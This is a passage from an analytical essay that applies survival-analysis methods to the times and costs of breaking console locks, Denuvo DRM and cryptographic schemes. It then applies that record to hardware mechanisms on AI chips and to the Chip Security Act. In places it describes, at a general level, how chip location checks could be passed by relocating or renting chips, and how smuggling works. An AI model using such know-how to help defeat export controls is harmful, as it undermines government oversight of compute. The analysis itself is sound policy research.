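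Failed projects distort the record more, because people who invest and find nothing rarely publish what they spent. In the comments on *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Domke argued that people need luck to find something, so spending a certain sum doesn't guarantee a certain hack. He asked who would invest money without knowing the outcome.

An abandoned project does contain information. If a team spends $80,000 and gives up, its cost to break is right-censored at $80,000, because success would have required more than that. The Kaplan-Meier method then works with money in place of time. Suppose eight similar teams attack eight similar restrictions:

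| Spending | Outcome | Teams not yet finished | Share needing more than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Broken | 8 | 88% |
| $20,000 | Broken | 7 | 75% |
| $30,000 | Abandoned | 6 | 75% |
| $40,000 | Broken | 5 | 60% |
| $50,000 | Abandoned | 4 | 60% |
| $80,000 | Abandoned | 3 | 60% |
| $120,000 | Broken | 2 | 30% |
| $150,000 | Abandoned | 1 | 30% |

The median cost of the four published successes is $30,000. Including the abandoned projects raises the median to $120,000. Even that is probably too low, because teams tend to give up when an attack is going badly, so the abandoned restrictions were likely harder to break than average. This bias is called informative censoring.

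Smart-card certification is one of the few fields where people routinely record failed attacks. The Joint Interpretation Library expects tests of a new chip to take about three person-months and says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. At $100 an hour, three person-months cost about $48,000. So when a laboratory finds no workable attack, the result is a cost censored at roughly that amount, not evidence that an attack would cost millions. The flaw behind EUCLEAK, for example, went undetected in about 80 certifications.

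Cost estimates can also be too high. The $170,000 figure came from earlier academic research, but a manufacturer that wants to reassure customers also has a reason to quote the price of a professional laboratory. An outsider who sees a low figure from an attacker and a high one from a vendor should first check whether both figures cover the same items.

### Market prices for exploits

Market prices seem to avoid these gaps, since a buyer pays one sum for the finished product. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits to resell to governments, advertised up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. A competitor, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024.

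These sums are far above the direct cost of the work. RAND's study of a private stockpile of exploits found that the group holding it typically needed about 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Two people working eight hours a day for that long, at $100 an hour each, would cost about $35,000. The full cost is higher, because this estimate leaves out the search for the flaw and taking over a modern phone usually requires several exploits in combination. But much of the price pays for things such as secrecy, reliability and the seller's legal risk. The price also depends on how badly governments want to get into phones.

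A market price is better than a published cost in one respect, because it can include spending on failed projects. Successful teams leave this spending, the term F, out of their reports, but firms that sell exploits for a living have to recover it. If one project in ten succeeds and a success sells for $2 million, a firm can spend up to $200,000 on each project before it loses money. In a competitive market, prices should therefore move towards the full cost, including F. An individual sale is a weaker guide. A hacker who has already found an exploit has spent the time whether or not it sells, and so may accept much less than it cost to find.

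Advertised prices are also maximum offers, not records of sales, and most are for remote attacks on phones. Hardly anyone advertises a price for breaking a console or secure enclave that the attacker physically holds. Hobbyists often give console hacks away, so a price of zero does not mean that a hack took no effort.

The price of a modchip may include none of the cost of the first break. A commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* mentioned chips that sold for $150 and thought the teams behind them had spent thousands of dollars on development. Domke replied that on most systems, the sellers had built on a break that somebody else had already published. In such cases the $150 covers only manufacturing, profit and the cost of turning a known break into a product.

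### When the ranking depends on prices

Even with complete figures, two people can disagree about which of two restrictions costs more to break. Suppose breaking restriction A takes 1,000 hours of work and $5,000 of equipment, while breaking B takes 200 hours and $60,000 of equipment.

| Cost of an hour | Breaking A | Breaking B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (hobbyist) | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| $69 | $74,000 | $73,800 |
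| $100 (company) | $105,000 | $80,000 |

B is much safer than A against hobbyists, but A is safer against a company that pays its engineers $100 an hour. The order reverses when labor costs about $69 an hour, and it would change again for a university that already owned the equipment.

Gupta and Rana show that the same thing happens with standard encryption schemes. Cryptographers measure the cost of an attack in bits, where n bits means 2ⁿ operations. If only computing time counts, breaking ML-KEM-768, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, costs 186 bits, and breaking the AES-192 cipher costs 192. AES-192 looks stronger. But the attack on ML-KEM-768 also needs an enormous amount of memory, about 132 bits' worth, while a search for an AES key needs almost none. With a weight m on memory, the cost of breaking ML-KEM-768 becomes

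186 + 132m

This equals 192 when m is 6/132, or about 0.045. Anyone who gives memory more than 4.5 percent of the weight of time will therefore conclude that ML-KEM-768 is the stronger of the two. At full weight, it leads by 126 bits. For the smaller pair, ML-KEM-512 and AES-128, the order reverses at a weight of about 12 percent. (The paper's abstract attaches the lower figure to this pair by mistake.)

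Gupta and Rana report that, in practice, NIST includes memory in its comparisons, while the French and German cybersecurity agencies do not. Gupta and Rana also prove that once an order reverses in this way, no single rating can rank the schemes correctly under every way of pricing resources. A claim that one hardware restriction costs more to break than another has the same weakness unless it specifies the attacker and the prices.

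### HAWK and the price of labour

AI is now changing one of those prices. The clearest evidence comes from HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK is a mathematical design rather than a hardware restriction, but the published account of what attacking it cost is unusually full.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and published it in July. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage charges. One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, worked with the model over a week, mostly on project management.

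The $100,000 leaves out the researcher's pay. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week adds $4,000, or about 4 percent of the total. The total still excludes the cost of training the model and whatever cryptographers had spent on HAWK during two years of public review. That review had not revealed the weakness, so the cost of finding it through human effort is censored. The amount spent is also unknown, because NIST's reviewers and outside experts left no record of it.

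The attack is better described as a severe weakening than as a complete break. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), it cut the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Even the reduced numbers are too large for anyone to carry out. The attack recovered a key for the much smaller HAWK-256 within hours on a single server. Repeating it on another key of that size would again take hours, in addition to the 60 hours already spent finding the attack. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength with larger keys, but small keys had been its main attraction. They withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

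AI may not have made the work cheaper. For $100,000, a company could hire an expert at $100 an hour for 1,000 hours, or about six months, and a good expert might have found the same attack in that time. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. AI clearly made the work faster and reduced the skill required, since a company without a specialist got an expert result in a week. If the charges for the same work fell by a factor of ten, the whole project would cost about $14,000.

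The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, again for about $100,000 and after about a week of work. That attack is far too slow to run, so nobody could test it directly. Anthropic says its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write it up. At $100 an hour, 300 to 500 hours would add $30,000 to $50,000 to the cost. Cryptography Engineering concludes that checking is now the bottleneck, except for attacks like the one on HAWK, where anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

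Breaks of hardware restrictions mostly resemble HAWK in this respect. They are easy to check, because a console either runs an unauthorised program or does not. But AI does not supply the consoles, the equipment or the months of automated trials that the Xbox One required. In the Switch example at the start, cutting all labour costs by 90 percent would reduce the total from $67,600 to $9,100, and equipment and destroyed devices would rise from 4 to 29 percent of it.

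Cheaper labour would also change which restrictions are the most expensive to break. In the earlier comparison, A was more expensive to break than B at $100 an hour, but at $10 an hour A would cost $15,000 and B $62,000. A design that relies on being laborious to analyse would lose most of its protection, while one that forces every attacker to buy or rent costly equipment would keep much more.

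## Comparing designs, periods and levels of attacker interest

Much of the advice people draw from the record rests on comparisons. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil argued that better security takes longer to hack, that hackers were breaking newer devices faster, and that Sony had kept the PlayStation 3 safe by allowing Linux on it. Each claim implies that one group of devices has a higher hazard than another, and testing that takes far more breaks than the record contains.

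### How many breaks a comparison needs

In the early 1980s the statistician David Schoenfeld worked out how many deaths or relapses a medical trial must observe to detect a difference between two groups of patients. The same formula works for breaks. Let HR be the hazard ratio, which is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other, and let p be the share of cases in the first group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

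breaks = 7.85 / (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Only breaks count towards the total. A hundred restrictions that nobody has broken add nothing to it.

| Hazard ratio | Breaks needed, equal groups | Breaks needed, 3 of 17 cases in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 190 | About 330 |
| 2 | About 65 | About 112 |
| 4 | About 16 | About 28 |

The sampling frame of 17 consoles contains 16 breaks, just enough to detect a fourfold difference in hazard between two equal groups. The chance of detecting a doubled hazard is only 28 percent, even though doubling the hazard would cut an average lifetime from four years to two. At the historical rate of 16 breaks in 27 years, the frame would reach the 65 breaks needed to detect a doubling reliably around 2110.

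### Stronger designs

To test whether better security lasts longer, an analyst must grade each design independently of how long it lasted. One crude grade is the number of security features listed in Steil's table. If signing and encryption count separately for the start-up software and for programs, the Wii has one feature, the first Xbox has three, and the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 have seven each.

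Nine devices in the 2007 table have both a feature list and a usable time. The iPod is not among them because its time is listed only as "under 12 months". The rank correlation between number of features and time is 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that devices with more features always lasted longer. This is below the roughly 0.7 needed for statistical significance with nine devices.

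Steil treated the weakly protected GameCube as an exception because hackers were busy with the Xbox. Without the GameCube, the correlation is 0.86, well above the threshold for eight devices. So whether the claim passes depends on one exception that Steil made after seeing the result. The 2010 table adds the iPad and fills in the iPhone's security features. With both devices and the GameCube included, the correlation is 0.20.

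Steil's excuse may well be right, but an analyst who accepts it has to make the same allowance in other cases. Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in the same month as the Wii and a year after the Xbox 360, so hackers had other targets then too. Those targets may explain some of the delay in hacking the PlayStation 3 that Steil attributes to OtherOS, Sony's option for installing Linux.

A commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* noted that the breaks themselves were not comparable. The hack of the first Xbox defeated its whole chain of security checks, and Microsoft could not repair the consoles it had already sold. The Xbox 360 hack used a flaw that an update could fix. A stronger design may therefore make recovery easier even if it does little to delay the first break, and a table of times to first break will not show that benefit.

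Microsoft's consoles are better evidence for the claim, because the maker stays the same while the design improves. The restrictions on the first Xbox lasted 4 months, those on the Xbox 360 lasted 13 months, and those on the Xbox One lasted 148 months. But three consoles would come out in that order by chance one time in six, so this is suggestive at most.

### Earlier and later consoles

Steil's impression that devices were being broken faster can be checked with the standard log-rank test, by comparing the eight of the 17 consoles launched from 2000 to 2006 with the nine launched from 2011 onwards. At each break, the analyst records the early group's share of the consoles that were unbroken until then. The sum of these shares is the number of early consoles expected to be broken if the launch period made no difference. The analyst compares this with the actual number, which is eight because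 every early console was broken.

Seven consoles have inexact dates, so the table gives the result for three ways of entering them.

| Treatment of inexact dates | Early breaks expected | Early breaks observed | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest possible | 4.6 | 8 | 5% |
| Middle of the range | 5.0 | 8 | 10% |
| Earliest possible | 7.0 | 8 | 58% |

In every row, the early consoles were broken sooner than expected, which is the opposite of what Steil thought. The top row makes the later consoles look longer-lasting, because six of the seven inexact dates are theirs. But even if the PlayStation 2 was broken as late as possible and the other six as early as possible, the expected number is 7.8 and the two periods look the same.

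So the frame doesn't support the claim that attackers break consoles faster than they used to, and it weakly supports the reverse. Steil was also thinking of phones and media players, which the frame leaves out, and attackers did break the iPhone and iPad quickly.

### Sony's OtherOS

Steil argues that OtherOS helped protect the console because hackers who wanted Linux or homebrew had little reason to attack a machine that already ran Linux, in a version Sony had sponsored. The console was hacked 11 months after Sony began selling a model without OtherOS.

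Other participants disputed the chronology. One commenter said that George Hotz, who announced the first hack, had used OtherOS to break in, and that Sony removed it from older consoles because of him. Someone replied that Hotz had started after the slim model came out and was looking for vulnerabilities that would also work on that model. If the commenter is right about the method, a permitted use can remove a motive for attacking while also giving attackers a place to start.

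Two commenters doubted that anyone could have found a flaw, built the PSJailbreak dongle and arranged its manufacture in the four months after Sony removed OtherOS from older consoles. This objection is much weaker if the count starts from the slim model's release. But the dongle's sellers promoted it for running copied games as well as homebrew, so the loss of Linux was probably not their main motive.

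The dispute over motive went beyond the PlayStation 3. A commenter who said he had written a console hack admitted that he did it for piracy. He said he added features to block copied games only as a "feable attempt" to protect himself legally. Nobody can check this anonymous confession, but it points to a weakness in Steil's table. Hackers have legal reasons to say they want homebrew, so their stated motives are unreliable.

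Domke said that modchip sellers generally build on hobbyists' breaks, but he named PSJailbreak, and probably the PlayStation 2 hacks, as exceptions. He also pointed out that hackers kept working on the PlayStation 3 after free copies of the PSJailbreak dongle had made piracy easy, because they wanted Linux back. This is the best evidence for Steil's theory because it concerns what people did rather than what they said about themselves.

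The timing of the break is much weaker evidence. Suppose the PlayStation 3 had a constant hazard of one break per 45 months and OtherOS made no difference. A console still unbroken when the slim model appeared at 34 months would have had a 22 percent chance of being broken within the next 11 months.

Between September 2009 and April 2010, Sony sold the slim model without Linux while owners of older models still had it. This was close to an experiment, because two groups of consoles had nearly the same security at the same time. But the two models shared most of their software, so a hack developed on one was likely to work on the other, and an analyst can't compare their times to break if the same hack breaks both.

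Restrictions tended to last longer on consoles that allowed hobby programs in some form. Three of the 17 did: the PlayStation 3, the Xbox One and the Xbox Series. Their restrictions lasted 45 months, 148 months and more than 64 months, respectively. Even with the latest possible dates for the other consoles, a log-rank test gives a probability of about 4 percent that a difference this large would arise by chance.

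There are good reasons to discount this. Steil formed his theory from the PlayStation 3, so that console can't also serve as a test of it. The other two consoles come from one company, have closely related designs, and were among the best protected of their time. Microsoft also opened the Xbox One's developer mode to ordinary owners only in 2016, more than two years after launch. A console counts as having such a mode only if it survives until the mode arrives. This effect, which statisticians call immortal time bias, makes permission look more protective than it is.

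Allowing homebrew on a console probably makes some capable people lose interest in breaking its restrictions. The record can't show how much this delays a break, because the consoles that allowed homebrew also had stronger designs.

### Breaks that come in groups

Schoenfeld's formula assumes that cases are independent, but hardware restrictions often are not. The flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip allowed people to break the Nintendo Switch's restrictions and also affected Android devices with the same family of chips. One person or team may break many products with the same skills and tools.

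A standard correction, originally for surveys that interview several people in one village, gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each related group, and ρ measures how alike the cases in a group are. ρ is 0 if the cases in a group fall independently and 1 if they all fall together.

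Suppose the 16 console breaks come in pairs that share a maker or a line of designs, with a within-pair correlation of ρ = 0.5. The effective sample size is 16 / 1.5, or about 10.7. The chance of detecting a fourfold difference then drops from 79 to 62 percent.

The correction matters most when all the cases in a group fall on the same side of a comparison, as when an analyst compares old designs with new ones. It matters less when each group contains cases from both sides. For example, if cheap and expensive games use the same version of a protection, that version affects both alike, and its effect largely cancels out.

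### Denuvo

The longest series of repeated breaks comes from Denuvo, software that publishers add to PC games to stop people from altering and copying them. Because it is software, its times to break should not be used as estimates for hardware. But it is more useful than Steil's table for studying what speeds up or delays a break, because publishers have used the same product, repeatedly updated, on many games since 2014, and crackers have usually wanted those games from the day of release.

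William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, analysed 86 Denuvo games released on Steam from September 2014 to the end of 2022. heise online's *Games* reports that more expensive and better-rated games were not cracked faster than others. According to TechSpot, popularity, genre and gameplay also had no apparent effect, and once piracy groups took an interest in a game, whether they cracked it quickly appeared random.

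The result makes very large effects of price or ratings unlikely but does not rule out moderate ones, so "random" is too strong a reading. Even if crackers had broken all 86 games, each independently of the others, a comparison of two equal groups would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubled hazard but only a 47 percent chance of detecting one 1.5 times as high. Fewer cracks would lower both chances.

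A game's popularity could strongly affect whether piracy groups take an interest in it and still have no effect on how long an attack takes. A study that considers only games under attack would miss popularity's influence on which games are attacked.

Volckmann compared cracked games with uncracked ones and estimated that a crack soon after launch costs a game about 20 percent of its total revenue, while a crack after 12 weeks costs almost nothing. To find out what predicts a crack, an analyst should instead enter each uncracked game as right-censored, because a game released in November 2022, for example, had been exposed to crackers for only a few weeks when the study period ended. Neither heise online nor TechSpot reports how Volckmann treated uncracked games in his tests of predictors.

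Publishers also remove Denuvo themselves, often after a few months. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* notes that many do so because a cracked version is already circulating. If a publisher removes Denuvo before anyone cracks the game, the censoring may be informative.

Whatever the effect of price or genre, the date of release made an enormous difference. The table follows Tom's Hardware's account.

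| Period | Time to crack a new game | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month | First version |
| Until 2017 | Hardly any cracks for about a year and a half | Upgraded protection |
| 2017 | Often the day of release | Crackers caught up |
| 2018 | Weeks or months | Another layer of protection |
| 2019 | Faster again | Crackers defeated the new layer |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked | More updates, and apparently only two active crackers |
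| 2026 | Hours, or before release | Bypasses that work on many games |

This table can show a trend in either direction, depending on the end points. Cracks became much faster from 2014 to 2017, much slower from 2017 to 2023, and faster than ever by 2026. People also forget the earlier cycles. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?* described a crack within weeks of launch as "unheard of" before 2026. But in October 2017, Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* called Denuvo probably the best system of its kind and said crackers regularly beat it within a day. It also mentioned rumours of a new version that would force crackers to start over, which is roughly what happened.

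This history is better evidence than the consoles that stronger designs last longer, because it involves the same company, the same kind of product and some of the same attackers. Cracks came more slowly after several major updates. But the effect wore off each time, so the updates delayed cracks by months or years without changing the long-run outcome.

The slow years from 2020 to 2025 are harder to interpret because there were so few attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten crackers each break two games a year, and then eight of them retire. The total drops from 20 games a year to 4, and the average game's hazard of being cracked drops by 80 percent, although cracking a game is no harder than before. An analyst who had only the dates of the cracks would attribute the drop to stronger protection. To separate the two explanations, the analyst would also need to know how many hours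 crackers spent on each game, including the ones they gave up on.

### The bypasses of 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a new way around Denuvo, demonstrated on the game *Persona 5 Royal*, with documentation that others could build on. It works from underneath Windows, and users have to switch off important security features to run it. Because it leaves Denuvo in place, Tom's Hardware calls it a bypass and reserves "crack" for removing the protection from a game. The coding rule counts both bypasses and cracks as breaks, since either one lets people play a copied game.

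The measured time depends heavily on whether a bypass or a full crack counts as a break. Crackers bypassed the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its release in early 2026, but a full crack took just over a month, more than 700 times as long. Outlook Respawn reports that crackers bypassed the protection on another game, *Pragmata*, two days before its official release, so its time to break is minus two days.

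Crackers bypassed Denuvo in old and new games at the same time. TechSpot reported that one group was publishing tens of bypasses a day and that the list of uncracked Denuvo games was shrinking rapidly. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, said at the end of March that it was preparing updated versions. Crackers later claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game outside virtual reality, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games*.

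Ordinary survival analysis can mislead when one method breaks many products at once. Imagine a protection that covers ten new games at the start of each year for six years. Nobody breaks any of them until the end of the sixth year, when one method opens all 60. This is a single event, so with m = 60 and ρ = 1 the effective sample size is 60/60, or one. But ten of the games are one year old when they are broken, ten are two, and so on up to six, so a Kaplan-Meier curve of these ages declines in even steps and gives a median of three years. The curve makes the breaks look gradual, although no game became more likely to be broken as it aged.

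An analyst looking at the same games the day before the break would have made a worse mistake by treating them as independent. The 60 games had gone 210 game-years without a break, so the rule of three would have excluded any hazard above 1.4 percent a year. But all the games depended on one protection, which had gone six years without a break, and that excludes only hazards above 50 percent a year.

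Full cracks come in groups too, because so few people make them. In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games, some from before 2020 and some from 2026. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the cracker had released five cracks in one day that month. Those 26 cracks carry about as much information as two independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and about as much as seven if ρ is 0.1.

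With so few attackers, the hazard can also fall for reasons unrelated to the protection. The group behind the bypasses had shut down by the end of September, and a member mentioned legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). But in November, Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo still did not know who voices38, the lawsuit's target, was and that new cracks were still appearing. If Denuvo finds voices38, games may suddenly start lasting longer with no change in their protection.

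### Launch year, calendar year and age

A restriction can be broken quickly because its design is weak, because it is at a vulnerable age, or because attackers everywhere have recently become more capable. These explanations correspond to launch date, age and calendar date. Since age is the calendar date minus the launch date, data alone cannot fully separate steady trends in all three without an outside assumption. If newer consoles are harder to break but attackers improve every year, the two trends can cancel out, and times to break will look stable.

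Sudden shifts are easier to recognise than steady trends, provided there are enough products to compare. The Denuvo bypasses stand out because attackers broke games of every age within weeks of each other. There are too few consoles to recognise a shift this way. In 2026 hackers publicly broke the Xbox One, a 2013 design, in March and the Switch 2, a 2025 design, in October. These breaks could reflect a general rise in the hazard, which is plausible because AI can help with the labour of attacking, or they could be a coincidence. At the average rate since 2000, about 12 percent of calendar years would have two or more console breaks by chance.

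## Applying the record to AI chips

Most of the dated breaks come from consoles and PC games, but people who cite them in policy debates usually want to know about the processors that train and run AI systems. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four mechanisms that chipmakers could add to these processors, in some cases through a software update:

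- Workload verification. The chip produces trustworthy measurements of what it has been doing, such as how much computation went into training a model, without revealing the model.
- Cluster configuration. Chips prove how many of them are connected at high speed, and could refuse to connect beyond a set number.
- Location verification. The chip helps to show where it is, so that exporters and governments can detect smuggling.
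- Offline licensing. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence.

Offline licensing and a cap on cluster size would prevent an owner from using chips in certain ways, as a console's lock does. Location and workload checks only report where a chip is or what it is running, so they fail when someone gets a false report accepted. The owner may have full use of the chip the whole time.

### Law and products in December 2026

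The American bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, deals with chip location. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven co-sponsors from both parties introduced it in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, signed off on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final text of the defence bill was still to come.

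The Act might not produce any restriction to break. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could require on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Only trackers would involve the chip itself. Under the committee-passed text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have a year from enactment to require some mechanism for exported chips. It would have until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms and two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanism could arrive as late as December 2027 and stronger ones in late 2030.

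Bill Foster, one of the co-sponsors, plans to go further with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, checked before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). That would be much closer to a console's lock. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could build the tracking the current bill would require. Nvidia did not confirm this, and its industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

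Nvidia already has a tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US neoclouds (companies that rent out AI processors) to use the tool, but gave no start date. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 processors. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

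Voltgrid News also relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks based on signal timing are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The checks also can't show who is using a chip. An owner could move chips to a building 15 miles away, or rent them to a forbidden customer over the internet, and pass every check. Neither would break the hardware restriction, though a government might regard both as failures of its policy.

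### How policy papers use precedents

Supporters of these mechanisms tend to cite locks in everyday use. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the think tank CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that much of the necessary technology was already on the market. Their examples include the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps; Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres; and the security modules that some online games use to prevent cheating.

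These examples are good evidence that companies can build such features and sell them at scale, but they provide little evidence of how long a feature lasts when the device's owner tries to break it. Google owns the machines it checks, so nobody with custody of them is trying to defeat the check. Some iPhone owners do try to break its restrictions, and Steil's table lists it as hacked after 11 days.

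O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure boot and trusted execution environments, which many chips already have, could support some of the mechanisms. Trusted execution has a long record of its own, and Intel's version had four well-known breaks in its first seven years. They also cite past events as evidence of demand: smugglers have diverted AI chips on a large scale, and some customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, against Nvidia's terms. Most lists of breaks leave out such evidence, which helps in judging how hard people will try to get around restrictions.

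*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) examines offline licensing and a "fixed set", which restricts the other chips that a chip can communicate with at high speed. The most similar case to the fixed set in the record is probably Nvidia's mining limiter, since in both cases the customer owns hardware that could do more than the seller allows. The limiter lasted 15 months before outsiders removed it completely on some cards, but this is a single case, and the cards were worth a few hundred dollars each.

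The *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (flexHEG) reports by James Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design. A separate processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce rules, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Banks have used tamper-responding security modules for decades, so they are a better precedent than any game console. Even so, in 2001 the Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from one of the best-protected models, IBM's 4758, through its software interface, without defeating the enclosure.

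Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND paper, wrote the best-known critique from inside the field, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024). He warned that owners may get around such mechanisms and said governments should compare them with simpler measures. To choose between a chip lock and more inspectors, a government needs to know how often such locks are broken, not only that they can be.

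A single example of a working or broken lock can't show how long restrictions on AI chips will last. Choosing the iPhone because it is in daily use selects on the outcome as much as choosing a console because hackers broke it. Someone may also have privately broken a lock that appears to work.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. Consoles are the best-documented class, but AI chips differ from them in at least five ways. The table shows the likely direction of each difference's effect, taken alone.

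| AI chips compared with consoles | Time to first break | First-break cost | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and large companies may attack | Shorter | Unknown | Longer |
| Fewer units, mostly in data centres | Longer | Higher for outsiders, little change for owners | Longer |
| Much higher value per chip | Unknown | Higher | Unknown |
| Inspectors may visit | Little change | Little change | Shorter |
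| Attackers gain from silence | Longer | Higher in total | Longer |

O'Gara and colleagues want the mechanisms to withstand skilled attackers, potentially including states. No state is known to have carried out any of the console breaks. A state can assign dozens of specialists at once and buy equipment that hobbyists can't afford, so it should break a mechanism sooner. The effect on cost is unclear, because a state may spend far more than the break requires.

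Attackers also have far fewer AI chips to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, often with more than 100,000 such chips each. This keeps most hobbyists from attacking the chips. But a company with its own data centre controls the building, the server and the operating system, and the 2025 attacks on secure enclaves required no more access than that.

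Expensive chips raise the cost of a first break, but they also make that cost small relative to the value of a large stock of chips. If a chip costs $30,000, replacing the two destroyed $300 consoles in the earlier Switch estimate with two chips would raise the total from $67,600 to $127,000. That is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but trivial for a company with 100,000 chips, worth $3 billion. For such a company, a first break costing $10 million would add $100 per chip, or 0.3 percent of the chip's price.

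The per-device cost could matter much more. If each chip also needed $5,000 of careful physical work, the total would be $510 million, or 17 percent of the hardware's value. A design that forces attackers to repeat slow physical work on every chip may therefore deter large-scale use even if someone breaks the first chip quickly, but a secret shared by all the chips would remove that protection.

Physical inspection has almost no parallel in the console record, since Microsoft and Sony never inspected consoles in customers' homes. Nvidia says it checks products at customer sites after shipment, and audits are one of the options in the Chip Security Act. If 5 percent of the chips at a site carry a visible modification and an inspector examines 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one modified chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

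Inspection would do little to delay the first break, because an attacker could work on a smuggled chip that no inspector knows about. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Inspection can still raise the cost of using a break at scale and shorten the time until someone notices, though it would miss a bypass that leaves no physical trace. Rehman also objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic", which would let owners anticipate them and move the evidence. Random or short-notice visits would be harder to prepare for.

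The largest difference may be that people who break restrictions on AI chips have more reason to keep quiet. Hobbyists usually publish because they want credit, and the next group builds on what they published. A smuggler or a state loses its advantage once the manufacturer knows about the flaw. Groups working in secret therefore have to repeat one another's work, which should delay the first break and raise total spending, but each break may stay hidden for years. Half of private software exploits were still secret after about five years. The restriction on an AI chip could therefore be broken for most of the chip's useful life without any public record of it.

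Supporters can reasonably argue that the precedents also understate what defenders can do. Spending $500 on protection would add less than 2 percent to the price of a $30,000 chip, but many consoles cost less than $500 in total. Location checks can also continue for as long as the chip is in use, and their operator can revoke a compromised key or demand an inspection. Such enforcement is harder with a console kept offline in someone's home.

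It is less certain that chipmakers would spend the money. Microsoft protected the Xbox because game sales paid for the hardware. Nvidia earns its money from selling chips, and a location check protects a government's policy more than Nvidia's revenue. O'Gara and colleagues point to a possible commercial motive, since chipmakers could use the same mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. A legal requirement could also motivate them, but a company that only has to satisfy a regulator may aim for the cheapest mechanism that qualifies.

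The disclosure lag is probably longer for AI chips than for consoles, and this is the clearest of the three comparisons. Better attackers shorten the time to first break, while scarcer hardware and a better-funded defender lengthen it. There is no good basis for assuming that these effects cancel.

### A forecast in steps

The first step is to define the event to forecast, since "the chip is hacked" is too vague. One workable definition is that someone outside the vendor gets a chip in a prohibited country to pass its location check, whether or not this becomes public. The calculation below starts when the first chip model with the check goes on sale and covers five years, a rough guess at how long a chip stays valuable for advanced work.

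The second step is to choose a range for the hazard, λ. A value of 0.24 a year is the highest compatible with the Xbox One's 12.3 years without a public break. A value of 0.05 a year, which implies an average life of 20 years, is an optimistic estimate for a well-funded design. For comparison, setting every uncertain date as late as possible gives the 17 consoles 16 breaks in 661 months of exposure, or 0.29 a year.

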